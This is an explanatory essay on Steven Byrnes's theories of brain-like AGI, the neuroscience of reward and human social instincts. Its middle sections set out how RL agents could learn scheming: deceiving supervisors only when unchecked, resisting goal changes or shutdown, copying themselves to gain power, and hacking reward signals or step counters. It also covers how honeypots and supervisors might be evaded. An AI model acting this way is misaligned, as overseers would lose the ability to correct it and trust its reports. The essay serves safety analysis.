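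Overrides could also correct fears. The psychiatrist David Burns recalled that a teacher once cured his fear of heights by having him stand on top of a 12-foot ladder. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished for good. Byrnes suggests that circuits in the brainstem eventually shut off the alarm because nothing was happening, and that this retrained the predictors. The story illustrates what an override would do, but one man's memory is weak evidence for the theory.

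The circuit is closely related to temporal-difference learning, a standard method in RL that corrects each estimate by using the next one, without waiting for the final result. The rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the present situation and s′ is the next one. V(s) and V(s′) are their estimated values, and r is the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, as in MuZero. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V(s). The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expects now and what it expected a moment ago. The learning rate α is the fraction of that gap corrected at each update.

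Suppose a chain has three steps: think of the bakery, buy cake, eat it. Eating ends the chain and brings the only reward, which is 1. Every value starts at 0, the steps update in order, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. On the first trial, the value of thinking of the bakery stays at 0, because buying, the next step, is still worth 0. Buying leads to the reward, so its error is 1 and its value rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, the error for thinking of the bakery is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its value rises to 0.225.

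| After trial | Value of "think of the bakery" | Value of "buy cake" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

With more trials, the values would approach 0.9 and 1. Thinking of the bakery has become attractive even though no reward has ever come at that moment.

In this example the value moves back only one step per trial. If each step lasted 0.3 seconds, a person would have to take roughly 10 million holidays before they could plan one a month ahead. Byrnes answers that a single idea can last through many steps. The idea of getting lunch stays active from the bus ride to the restaurant until the first bite, so one lunch may be enough to link that idea with food.

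He also departs from the textbook definition of value, the discounted sum of all future rewards. He thinks the brain forecasts something closer to the next override alone. For example, a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. People can still turn down a sweet that would bring disaster tomorrow, because they think about tomorrow when they consider eating it.

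Someone who finds cake attractive still needs a plan to get some. Byrnes thinks that daydreaming about something often comes before brainstorming, which often comes before a workable plan and then getting it. The predictors learn this pattern early in life, so valence rises with each move from daydream towards plan. One reader objected that vividly imagining cake probably activates the idea of eating it more strongly than looking up a cash machine on the way to buy eggs does. Byrnes replied that people can tell fantasies from workable plans, so the cortex must contain some signal of the difference, and the predictors can learn to use it. He doesn't know what the signal is and says he has no rigorous model of this step, which is a significant gap because this step turns a want into a plan.

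### Why one score is not enough

Byrnes's best evidence that the brain learns other forecasts besides the overall one comes from an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, which he discusses in *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* (2024). The researchers used rats that had never lacked salt. A small stick came out of the cage wall for eight seconds, and then a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats came to dread the stick, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected the rats with chemicals that made them feel severely short of salt. Almost at once, the rats went to the stick and gnawed at it, although they had never tasted salt when they needed it.

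If the rats had learned only a score for the stick, that score would have stayed low, because all their experience of the stick was bad. But if a separate predictor had learned to forecast the taste of salt, an innate rule could make that forecast attractive as soon as the body needed salt. The experiment is good evidence that rats predict more than a score, but it doesn't show that they have hundreds of specialised predictors. A planner that imagined the taste and then consulted its reward function would behave the same way.

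Another experiment seems to contradict this one. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. Only rats that had earlier drunk the sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more often than they pulled the chain.

To explain the difference, Byrnes proposes that forecasts of bodily events reach only seconds ahead, while the forecast of valence reaches much further. The salt came as soon as the stick withdrew, but a rat that pressed the lever still had to walk to a dispenser and open a flap. In a 1992 study, Balleine found that rats trained while hungry still pressed the lever eagerly when full, but didn't bother to open the flap. A 1995 follow-up varied the delay and confirmed that it mattered.

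Dickinson noticed something similar on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon, but felt ill only when he got close to the stalls. On Byrnes's account, his valence forecast led him to go there, and a forecast of nausea arose when he arrived.

### What dopamine recordings add

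Byrnes thinks that dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others, carries the corrections to the predictors. The evidence for this is strong in the case of valence, and *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts it. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques behaved much like the prediction error in the temporal-difference rule. The neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. They didn't react to a reward the monkey fully expected, and they fired less when an expected reward didn't come. In the cake example, the error on eating likewise falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 over the three trials.

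Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. A rat that already knows a light predicts food learns almost nothing about a tone added to the light, because the food is no surprise. When Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons in an experiment of this kind, the rats did learn about the added cue.

Other recordings don't fit a single error signal. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues, 2026) reports dopamine measurements from four brain regions in seven thirsty mice. The mice learned that a tone came before a drop of water. The researchers then sometimes gave water without the tone, withheld the water after the tone, or blew a puff of air at the mouse. In two parts of the striatum, dopamine rose more for unexpected water than for expected water and fell when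 the water didn't come. In the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex, dopamine rose when the water didn't come. The air puff raised dopamine in all four regions, although the mice clearly disliked it and licked less on the next trials.

Byrnes's theory can explain part of this. A predictor that learns when to freeze in terror needs a positive correction when something bad happens, and he places such predictors in parts of the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, one of the striatal regions in the study. But he doesn't place them in the dorsal striatum, where the puff also raised dopamine. Bouchard and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that dopamine reflects both the prediction error and the physical strength of the stimulus. Their sensors measured the total dopamine in each region, so the results can't show whether individual neurons train separate predictors.

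Some rat experiments suggest that dopamine also reflects errors in predicting things other than value. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that dopamine neurons fired more when a reward came with extra drops and also when only its flavour changed. This fits a brain with separate predictors for different tastes. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine also tracked rats' errors in predicting cues that had no value to them. This is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's model, in which Thought Assessors forecast things of innate concern.

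Several rival theories also explain why dopamine neurons differ. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) describes one in which different neurons compute reward prediction errors from different inputs, such as separate features of what an animal sees. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) lists others, including one in which each neuron tracks a different part of the range of possible rewards. By contrast, *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a 2019 review, describes the reward prediction error itself as fairly uniform across neurons.

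Byrnes admits that he has no conclusive proof. He used to argue from the diversity of dopamine signals, but he cut most of that discussion after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw convinced him that the results of one study he relied on had another explanation. Recordings of dopamine signals are good evidence that the brain learns to forecast value by correcting its errors. They are much weaker evidence for the hundreds of other predictors he proposes.

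### The hunger striker

*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* claims that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from innate drives. Byrnes gives the example of someone on hunger strike for freedom. He thinks her wish to eat and her wish for freedom both come from innate drives, which happen to conflict, as hunger and sleepiness can. She might say instead that her wish to eat comes from her body and her wish for freedom comes from reason.

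He starts his argument by asking why someone cares about freedom and not about ironing the creases out of banknotes. If she answers that freedom leads to something else, he asks why she cares about that. The answers have to stop somewhere, and he thinks they stop at something that simply feels good or bad because of an innate drive.

The striker puts much more foresight into the strike than into getting food, which is puzzling if both desires have the same kind of source. Byrnes explains this in his post *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (last revised July 2026). Elaborate plans require people to think about themselves, for instance about what they will do when tempted. This also reminds them of how they look to others, which triggers pride and other social instincts. The striker likes the thought of bread but hates the thought of herself giving in for it. Any clever scheme to weaken her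 own resolve would make her picture herself giving in, so she would drop it. Thinking about herself makes the strike more attractive, so she can plan for it freely, perhaps by announcing it in public so that giving up would be embarrassing.

Hunger can still determine what a person does if they act before reflecting. Byrnes describes a smoker who is trying to quit. He won't calmly plan to visit a friend because the smell of smoke there will break his resolve, but he may find and light a cigarette before he has thought about himself at all.

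Willpower, on this account, means holding the thought of succeeding so firmly in mind that the thought of food can't replace it. Byrnes proposes that an innate drive makes holding one's attention this way unpleasant, because doing so shuts out stray thoughts that are sometimes useful. If it takes too much effort, the valence of the whole plan turns negative and the hunger striker eats. Byrnes says he knows of no experiment that has looked for this drive.

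The account explains how she keeps to her hunger strike better than it explains why she cared about freedom. Byrnes concedes that the drive behind a love of freedom is much less obvious than the one behind hunger. Pride would help explain why she cares if people she respects admire the cause, but some people suffer in secret for causes that nobody around them shares. Byrnes would probably have to say that these people care about how they would look to someone they imagine.

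The hunger striker may also feel that the wish for freedom is her own, while hunger is an urge from outside. Byrnes argues in *The Active Self* that a desire feels like our own when we find the thought of ourselves pursuing it attractive. Or she may identify with her wish for freedom because she thinks it is the better one. In psychological experiments, people tended to assume that everyone has a true self that wants to act morally.

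### Could reason supply a motive?

Byrnes also supports his claim with the example of a MuZero whose reward is always 0, which would never come to care about justice. Under the temporal-difference rule, if r is always 0 and every value starts at 0, the prediction error is 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0, so no value ever changes. If the values started out random, training would shrink them towards 0.

MuZero's designers made reward the only source of its motives, but the dispute is over whether people are like that. Philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant hold that a person can do the right thing because she recognises that it is right, whatever her drives are. Byrnes appeals to Hume's law, which holds that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that are only about what is, though he notes that not everyone accepts it. Even if the law is true, it only limits which conclusions follow from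 which premises. Someone's belief that an act is right might still move her to do it, however she came to believe it. To rule that out, Byrnes needs the further claim that beliefs never motivate anyone without a separate desire, which philosophers also dispute.

The evidence from sociopaths and mice partly supports him. Understanding ethics is evidently not always enough to make someone care about it, and at least some care for others depends on the hypothalamus. But reason may still contribute in people who do care.

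The Kantian objection is much weaker for a machine that learns the way MuZero does. Its update rule changes its values only in response to reward, so understanding a good argument for justice would not by itself make it want justice.

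## Why a simple reward function could produce a scheming agent

If a brain-like AGI gets all its desires from its reward function, the programmers' choice of that function matters a great deal. Most reward functions in reinforcement learning are simple and reward a result the designers want, such as winning a game. Byrnes thinks a very capable agent trained this way would behave well when people were watching and look for chances to do terrible things when they weren't.

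### Two ways to get the wrong goal

*The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of Byrnes's introductory series, describes two classic failures: specification gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns desires that don't match the reward function. For a brain-like AGI, goal misgeneralisation would mean its value function rated some plans much higher or lower than the reward they would bring.

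In 2016, OpenAI reported a case of specification gaming in an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, with the game's score as the reward. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, identifies a common source of such mistakes, which is that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. Hitting targets was supposed to be a step towards winning the race, but the agent was rewarded for the hits themselves.

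In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues documented goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, a game of running and jumping. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the far right. The reward function was fine, but going right had always earned the same reward as getting the coin, so training didn't favour the goal of getting the coin.

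An AGI would face this ambiguity constantly, because it could think of plans unlike anything it had tried. Its value function would have to judge these plans by how much they resembled old ones. The AGI might also know about a penalty in its reward function that had never been triggered. The penalty would not yet have shaped its desires, so the AGI might delete it from its own code before triggering it.

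More accurate predictions of reward wouldn't necessarily help. An agent that predicted its reward perfectly would see that it could get the most reward by hacking into the reward signal. Byrnes therefore wants to prevent some updates to the value function even though they would make it more accurate.

A wrong goal doesn't have to be malicious to be dangerous. Byrnes imagines an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees that its programmer is about to give it a different goal. The thought of letting her gets a low valence, because cancer would then be less likely to be cured, so the AGI drops it. The thought of tricking her gets a higher valence. Money, influence and copies of itself would also help the AGI cure cancer, as they would help with almost any ambitious project, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. It applies mainly to agents that care about the fairly distant future,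 since the benefits of gathering power take time to arrive.

### Learning not to get caught

Byrnes makes his main argument in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. The name comes from a school of psychology that studied behavior and refused to discuss thoughts. The definition covers both points in a video game and human ratings of a chatbot's replies. One of the few exceptions in ordinary RL is a reward for curiosity, which depends on what the agent already knows.

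The argument begins with two premises. An agent can learn to follow a rule only by sometimes breaking it and losing reward, and no supervisor catches every violation. The agent will therefore get away with some violations, perhaps only trivial ones at first, such as leaving a minor flaw out of a report. Its history of rewards then fits "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" better than it fits "follow the rules". Since the value function learns to predict reward, it will shift towards the version with the exception.

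Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an honest report earns 10, a deceitful one earns 15 if nobody notices, and deceit that the supervisor detects earns −20. If the chance of detection is q, deceit earns on average

15(1 − q) − 20q = 15 − 35q

which is more than 10 whenever q is below 1/7, or about 14%.

The supervisor might respond by checking 30% of the reports thoroughly enough to catch any deceit. Always deceiving would then be a bad policy. But an agent that could tell which reports the supervisor would check could be honest in those and deceitful in the rest.

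| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always honest | 10 |
| Always deceitful | 15 − 35 × 0.3 = 4.5 |
| Deceitful only when unchecked | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 15 = 13.5 |

A harsher penalty wouldn't change the last figure, because this agent never incurs it. Raising the reward for honesty to 15 would remove the incentive to deceive, but that is hard in practice. A supervisor who can't tell a real success from a convincing fake will reward both equally, while an honest agent has to admit its failures.

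The agent may not settle on plain honesty, even though it is a simpler rule. Byrnes argues that MuZero can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue, so a much more capable agent could surely learn that breaking rules is bad except when nobody will find out.

The last step goes from small violations to enormous ones. Byrnes compares the agent to a child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and decides he would like to go to outer space. He means it, though he has no way of getting there. Similarly, an AI that had enjoyed getting away with small things might like the idea of secretly sending a copy of itself onto the internet to gather money and power. The copy could help with almost anything the original wanted. To help it write a great scientific paper, for example, the copy could run extra experiments and hire ghostwriters. Byrnes counts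 the AI as scheming if it hides such a wish and waits for an opportunity, even if none ever comes.

The step from small deceptions to seizing power is the least certain part of the argument. People who cheat on their expenses rarely want to overthrow the government. Byrnes could answer that most of them also care about other people, which the AI would not. But his argument still depends on the AI either seeing a small deception and a seizure of power as similar enough that one makes the other attractive, or working out for itself that power would be useful.

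### Traps and better supervisors

Developers could set traps (honeypots) that look like safe opportunities to misbehave, and punish the agent for taking them. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check but doubts they would remove the desire to misbehave. He imagines a prisoner whom the guards have harshly punished for several escape attempts. Then a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus outside is about to leave for a country that won't send him back. The prisoner will get on the bus, because his punishments taught him which escapes fail but didn't make him want freedom any less.

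The prisoner wanted freedom before he first tried to escape, whereas an agent might start with no desire to deceive. If its supervisors caught nearly all its early attempts at deception, it might never develop that desire. Honeypots could therefore help more early in training than the analogy suggests.

One commenter objected that supervisors only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. The commenter also thought Byrnes was imagining flawless schemers and flawed AI assistants, when both would have similar abilities. Byrnes revised his post to acknowledge that assistants might stop small violations from growing into large ones. He maintained that they would miss some violations, so the agent would still learn to want to avoid getting caught.

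The same commenter pointed out that rewards cover a limited period. If training never rewards anything that takes longer than a week to pay off, it shouldn't encourage slow schemes to gain power. Byrnes replied that people's plans aren't limited in this way, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan.

Another reader asked why the argument wouldn't also apply to a reward function that depended on the agent's thoughts. If the inspection of those thoughts was imperfect, the agent might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed. He had already written that the post's main weakness was that it didn't explain exactly how the argument fails for some reward functions of this kind. This is a serious gap, because he thinks such reward functions are the only hope.

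### The Era of Experience

In "The Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed that AI agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as health data, exam results or profits. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements to suit the user's request. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and number of steps for a user who wanted to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wanted to learn Spanish. The user's satisfaction would help to adjust the network over time. Silver and Sutton suggested that people could correct a bad reward function gradually, so that an agent told to make paperclips would change its behavior when people became worried.

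In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), Byrnes cites this plan as one that would obviously have horrifying results if an agent ruthlessly maximised the reward. He recommends putting the words "ruthlessly maximize" in front of any proposed reward. For example, an agent that ruthlessly maximised presses of an "approve" button might kidnap the supervisor's children and force her to keep pressing, even though the reward might seem to encourage helpfulness. An agent with a fitness reward could likewise tamper with the user's step counter.

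Rewarding the agent for a person's satisfaction doesn't solve the problem, because the reward can only depend on what she reports. The agent could flatter, mislead or threaten her. It could also exploit mistakes in the network that combines the measurements, just as it could with a network trained on human ratings. Designers could penalise the agent for doing anything too unfamiliar, but Byrnes thinks this would also stop it from having the original ideas that make such an agent worth building.

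A reader of his post on behaviorist rewards suggested that when the agent is very unsure how good a plan is, it could assume the plan is bad and then look for a safe way to find out, such as a small experiment. This would leave more room for originality than a fixed penalty. But the agent would have to know when it was unsure, and a flawed reward function can make it confident that a bad plan is good.

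Gradual correction also assumes that the agent will allow it. If the agent could foresee that worried people would change its reward, it might hide whatever would worry them. Silver and Sutton's plan could still work well for agents too weak to do this, but Byrnes's objection concerns stronger agents. Silver, at Ineffable Intelligence, and Sutton, at Oak Lab, now have research efforts focused on this kind of AI.

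### Three arguments for ruthlessness

Byrnes calls an AI ruthless if it doesn't care whether people live or die, except as a means to its goals. In *Foom & Doom 2* he discusses three reasons to expect an AI to care only about future results and to do whatever achieves them. He wrote in a 2026 comment that all three point in the right direction but none is an airtight proof.

One reason is competition between AIs, since those with no scruples might defeat the rest. In 2025 Byrnes didn't think this was a strong argument. He expects the first superintelligence to prevent any rivals from arising, and it could do so without being completely ruthless. He is confident that an AI equal to a million high-speed copies of John von Neumann, a mathematician with ordinary human scruples, could keep control indefinitely. In 2026 he ranked this argument second and was still somewhat optimistic about the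 risk from competition for the same reason, though he finds the prospect of a single all-powerful AI terrifying in other ways.

*The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, gives another reason for doubt. People choose which AIs to develop further, and they can choose docile ones even in a ruthless market. The paper accepts that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. However, people can only select for docility they can observe, and a scheming AI would also appear docile.

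An AI's desires might also compete with each other. As the AI reflected, its desires about the future might gradually override the others, such as a wish to be honest. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or at least overstated, though he isn't sure. He says people tend to picture these other desires as rules that an AI obeys grudgingly while it looks for loopholes, but a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend puts all her intelligence and creativity into being one.

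Byrnes considers the strongest argument to be the one from training. Training favours agents that get more reward, and in the limit the most successful agents will pursue it by any available means. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues that an AI that, unlike a language model, doesn't copy people could run an innovative company for years only by searching for actions that would bring about what it wanted, and that this search would favour whatever worked.

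He limits this argument in two ways. RL doesn't generally find the best possible strategy, especially in an environment as complicated as the real world. He also thinks the argument applies to brain-like AGI only because programmers normally use behaviorist reward functions. If a better kind of reward function exists, training could produce an AI that is both capable and kind.

### Does reward become the goal?

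The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that "reward is not the optimization target". By this he meant that reward shapes an agent during training without necessarily becoming what the agent wants. In a simple method called policy gradient, the change after the agent takes action a in situation s is

Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the numbers inside the agent, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The ∇ term is the direction to shift the numbers to make that action more likely. The reward R and the learning rate α only determine how far to shift them. An agent rewarded for picking up litter therefore gets better at noticing litter and more inclined to pick it up. Nothing in the formula makes the agent want reward, and it may never think of tampering with its reward counter.

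The CoinRun result supports Turner's view, since that agent learned to go right and showed no sign of caring about reward. Byrnes agrees that RL agents don't perfectly maximise reward, but says his conclusion doesn't require them to. An agent can make mistakes and have inconsistent desires and still be ruthless. One that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be no safer for people than one that wanted only paperclips, unless the mixture also included real concern for people.

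An agent might acquire a motive by chance and have it reinforced. Suppose it gets a reward whenever its supervisor smiles. It could help her because it is kind or because it wants her to smile, and at first both motives would earn reward. Byrnes expects the agent to end up wanting smiles, because a smile is an easier concept to learn than kindness, comes closer in time to the reward, and matches it more reliably.

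Byrnes also thinks Turner's supporters mostly have in mind agents that don't plan. An agent that has never touched its reward counter hasn't been reinforced for doing so, but an agent that plans can predict what would happen if it did. He admits that he finds parts of their theory confusing and may not be answering it well.

The variety of the training may also matter. In the toy mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward became more likely to take over as training grew more diverse, even if it started out very rare. A habit that works in every environment has an advantage over one that works only with litter. The model is too simple to show how a real agent would turn out, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of motives that resemble reward-seeking. Turner's view may therefore hold for narrowly trained agents but not for an AGI that has learned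 to do almost everything.

### People learn from reward too

If Byrnes is right about the brain, people use RL and planning too, yet most aren't ruthless. He attributes this to innate drives whose rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking about others. He therefore takes people as evidence that a solution probably exists. He calls RL a terrifying way to build AGI, but doesn't say it is sure to be fatal.

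Evolution produced these drives through trial and error over an immense number of brains. Byrnes cites a 2020 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that implies evolution used about as much computation as training GPT-5 a quadrillion times. AI developers can't search on that scale. They can write a reward function and adjust a few settings, but Byrnes thinks that with today's knowledge, any choice of settings would produce a ruthless agent.

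This reply depends on Byrnes's account of human kindness, which is unproven. Some kindness might come from growing up among people who reward it and punish cruelty. Byrnes thinks such lessons don't work on someone without the right drives. He cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, in which therapy sessions about empathy mainly made a psychopath better at faking it. The example fits his theory, but it is an anecdote about an adult and shows little about how drives and upbringing combine in an ordinary child.

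### Fixing problems while systems are weak

RL researchers usually fix a bad reward function by trial and error. For the burning boat in CoastRunners, they could add rewards for passing points along the proper course. Byrnes expects this method to keep producing impressive and profitable systems for quite a while.

He thinks it will fail once an agent can foresee that people may turn it off. The agent will plan for that, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might hide what it wants until it can resist. There may be no failed attempt to learn from, because the agent, like most people planning a coup, may wait until it is fairly confident of winning.

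But weaker versions should come first, as Greenblatt argued, and developers might notice bad behaviour in those. Byrnes accepts this for the sake of argument but doubts that developers would know how to fix it. In his example, a student used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a program for playing a version of tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The program learned to request moves so far away that its opponents crashed, and it won by default. A programmer can block that trick and every later one until the program plays properly, but it will still be indifferent to everything except winning. Byrnes says researchers have had ruthless programs like this for decades and still don't know how to make a kind one.

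Blocking a trick doesn't improve a program's motives. But the tic-tac-toe program didn't know that people exist, so nobody could have used it to study how an agent comes to care about them. A weak brain-like AGI would know about people, and researchers could try different reward functions on it and compare the results. They couldn't tell from its behaviour alone whether its motives had improved or it had only become better at hiding them, so they would need another way to check.

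## How human social instincts might work

Byrnes bases his hope that a good reward function exists on the innate drives behind human kindness, and he has been trying to explain those drives since 2019. The hard part is explaining how a drive specified by genes could respond to something as complicated as a friend's sadness.

### The symbol-grounding puzzle

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth post of his introductory series, Byrnes imagines feeling stung when an acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. On his theory, the sting comes from a circuit in the Steering Subsystem. But he had to learn about Rita, politics and how people hint at things, and genes cannot wire a circuit to that knowledge, just as they cannot wire one to the idea of cake.

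Cake at least has a sweet taste that innate circuits can recognise, but no particular sight or sound always comes with an insult. Learning alone doesn't explain the connection, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that marks the right answers, and some circuit would already have to recognise insults to send that signal. This is a version of the symbol-grounding problem, which is how symbols inside a system get connected to what they stand for. Byrnes admits that the problem may have no solution within his theory, in which case his theory of the cortex is wrong.

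Byrnes thinks the desire to be admired is innate rather than learned, because children crave admiration very early, even when it gets them nothing. He would also be much more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. The desire seems to exist in every culture but varies a lot in strength, as sensitivity to pain does, whereas nearly everyone learns to scratch an itch with their fingernails. These are mostly everyday observations, and a habit learned from very common rewards might show the same pattern.

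### From a smile to a feeling

Byrnes proposed a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), which he has since turned into a preprint. In his proposal, crude detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. Any of them can switch on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that roughly means "I am thinking of another person". Predictors then learn which thoughts tend to accompany the signal, so that thinking about an absent friend can switch it on too. In the same way, people get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them, even before they see it.

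The predictors could easily learn the wrong association. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, a predictor might link Swift with fear. Byrnes thinks the spider detector prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider before the predictor updates. A critic asked why someone who sees a spider land on an exercise bike doesn't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes replied that they probably do, very slightly, and that the fear fades after a few harmless bikes.

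These parts could produce a social feeling. Suppose Ana sees her friend Zoe smiling. Ana has often noticed herself smiling when she was pleased, so her cortex links smiles with pleasure. One of her predictors has learned to recognise her own pleasure from activity in her cortex. Zoe's face sets off a detector, which draws Ana's attention to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from the state of her own body. During that moment, Ana's idea of pleasure doesn't have to match what she feels, so Zoe's smile can activate it. The predictor then responds much as it would to Ana's own pleasure, but more weakly.

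Byrnes calls this response a transient empathetic simulation. The Steering Subsystem receives a faint forecast of pleasure and a signal that Ana is thinking of another person, which together indicate that somebody else is pleased. This would solve the puzzle without requiring a gene to locate the idea of Zoe. It would work only for feelings, because the Steering Subsystem has its own signals for pleasure, pain and fear but none for the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone.

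One of Byrnes's readers suggested a simpler mechanism, in which people have innate responses to particular facial expressions. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

### Why the echo doesn't fade

Ana's brain would normally unlearn this echo, because Zoe's feelings are a poor guide to what is happening in Ana's body. For example, suppose a predictor of Ana's pain adds up one weight for each active idea. When Ana is in pain, the active ideas are "pain" and "me", and the right answer is 1. When Zoe is in pain, they are "pain" and "Zoe", and the right answer is 0 because Ana isn't hurt. All the weights start at 0, and the predictor corrects its errors a little at a time.

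| | Learns only from Ana's pain | Learns from both |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "pain" | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Weight of "me" | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Weight of "Zoe" | 0 | −1/3 |
| Forecast when Ana is in pain | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast when Zoe is in pain | 1/2 | 0 |

The predictor that learns from both kinds of event ends up with no echo. Byrnes therefore proposes that the predictor learns only while Ana is paying attention to her own body, as in the first column. It keeps making forecasts while she pays attention to Zoe, but its weights don't change.

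Ana also needs to learn how Zoe's presence is likely to affect her. A second predictor, which learns while Ana is looking at things, could do this. If Zoe were a bullying boss, it would predict stress whenever Zoe approached. Ana's brain could then register both that Zoe is cheerful and that Ana is likely to be stressed.

### One circuit, four kinds of reward

The Steering Subsystem still has to turn Zoe's apparent feeling into a motive for Ana. Byrnes proposes a circuit whose output is roughly

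reward = importance × friendliness × apparent pleasure

Importance is a brief jump in Ana's bodily arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake in dealing with Zoe. Friendliness is positive if Zoe feels like a friend and negative if she feels like an enemy. Apparent pleasure is negative if Zoe seems to be suffering. Ana therefore feels bad when a friend suffers and good when an enemy does.

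This circuit can also make people want to be liked. The detectors respond strongly when someone makes eye contact with you, turns round, or walks up to say hello. At these moments the other person is usually thinking about you, so the circuit often rewards you for how they feel about you in particular. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
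|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

Byrnes argues that a single circuit could produce both sympathy and the wish for approval, but in different strengths in the same person, because people differ in what sets the circuit off. Someone who hardly reacts to a distant voice but reacts strongly to eye contact would mostly learn to want approval. He therefore predicts that extraverts and thrill-seekers, who he thinks have low arousal, will tend to care more about status, relative to compassion, than other people do. He hasn't checked this, and he says many other factors could hide the effect.

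### Sympathy Reward and looking away

Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to see or imagine a friend doing well and unpleasant to see or imagine a friend suffering. This leads people to help their friends. Byrnes thinks it also shapes moral principles, because people judge a principle such as "nobody should suffer" partly by whether the thought of it feels good.

But Ana could also end the unpleasant feeling without relieving her friend's suffering. She could stop thinking about her friend, persuade herself that her friend is fine, or come to see her friend as unimportant, as an enemy or as less than a person. Byrnes explains dehumanisation as a way of avoiding such feelings. Someone who concentrates on a stranger's deformities and ignores the face, or who pictures the stranger as a kind of machine, may never set off the signal for thinking of another person. Because dehumanising people brings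 relief, a person who feels sympathy can have a motive to dehumanise those who arouse it.

Byrnes is puzzled that people don't always look away. He suggests that this is partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate, because anxiety can hold their attention on a problem, and because they feel love for and interest in other people. With so many competing influences, the theory can explain both helping and turning away, but it makes few firm predictions about which will happen.

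Sympathy can also lead people to help one person at the expense of others, or to make someone happier against their wishes. Byrnes gives the example of secretly putting an antidepressant in an unhappy person's drink. He thinks Approval Reward usually stops people from doing such things, since the person would object.

A reader pointed out that soldiers sometimes feel compassion for a wounded enemy. Byrnes answered that a person can seem like a friend or an enemy depending on what we notice about them, and that this can change within a second or two. That may be true, but it makes the friendliness setting hard to measure separately from the feelings it is meant to explain.

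### Approval Reward and the imagined audience

Approval Reward makes it pleasant when friends and people we admire seem to feel good about us, and unpleasant when they seem to feel bad. *Social drives 2* (2025) uses this reward to explain why people seek credit and status, avoid blame and follow norms. Thirteen-year-olds copy the tastes of seventeen-year-olds and ignore those of forty-year-olds because they care much more about what the seventeen-year-olds think.

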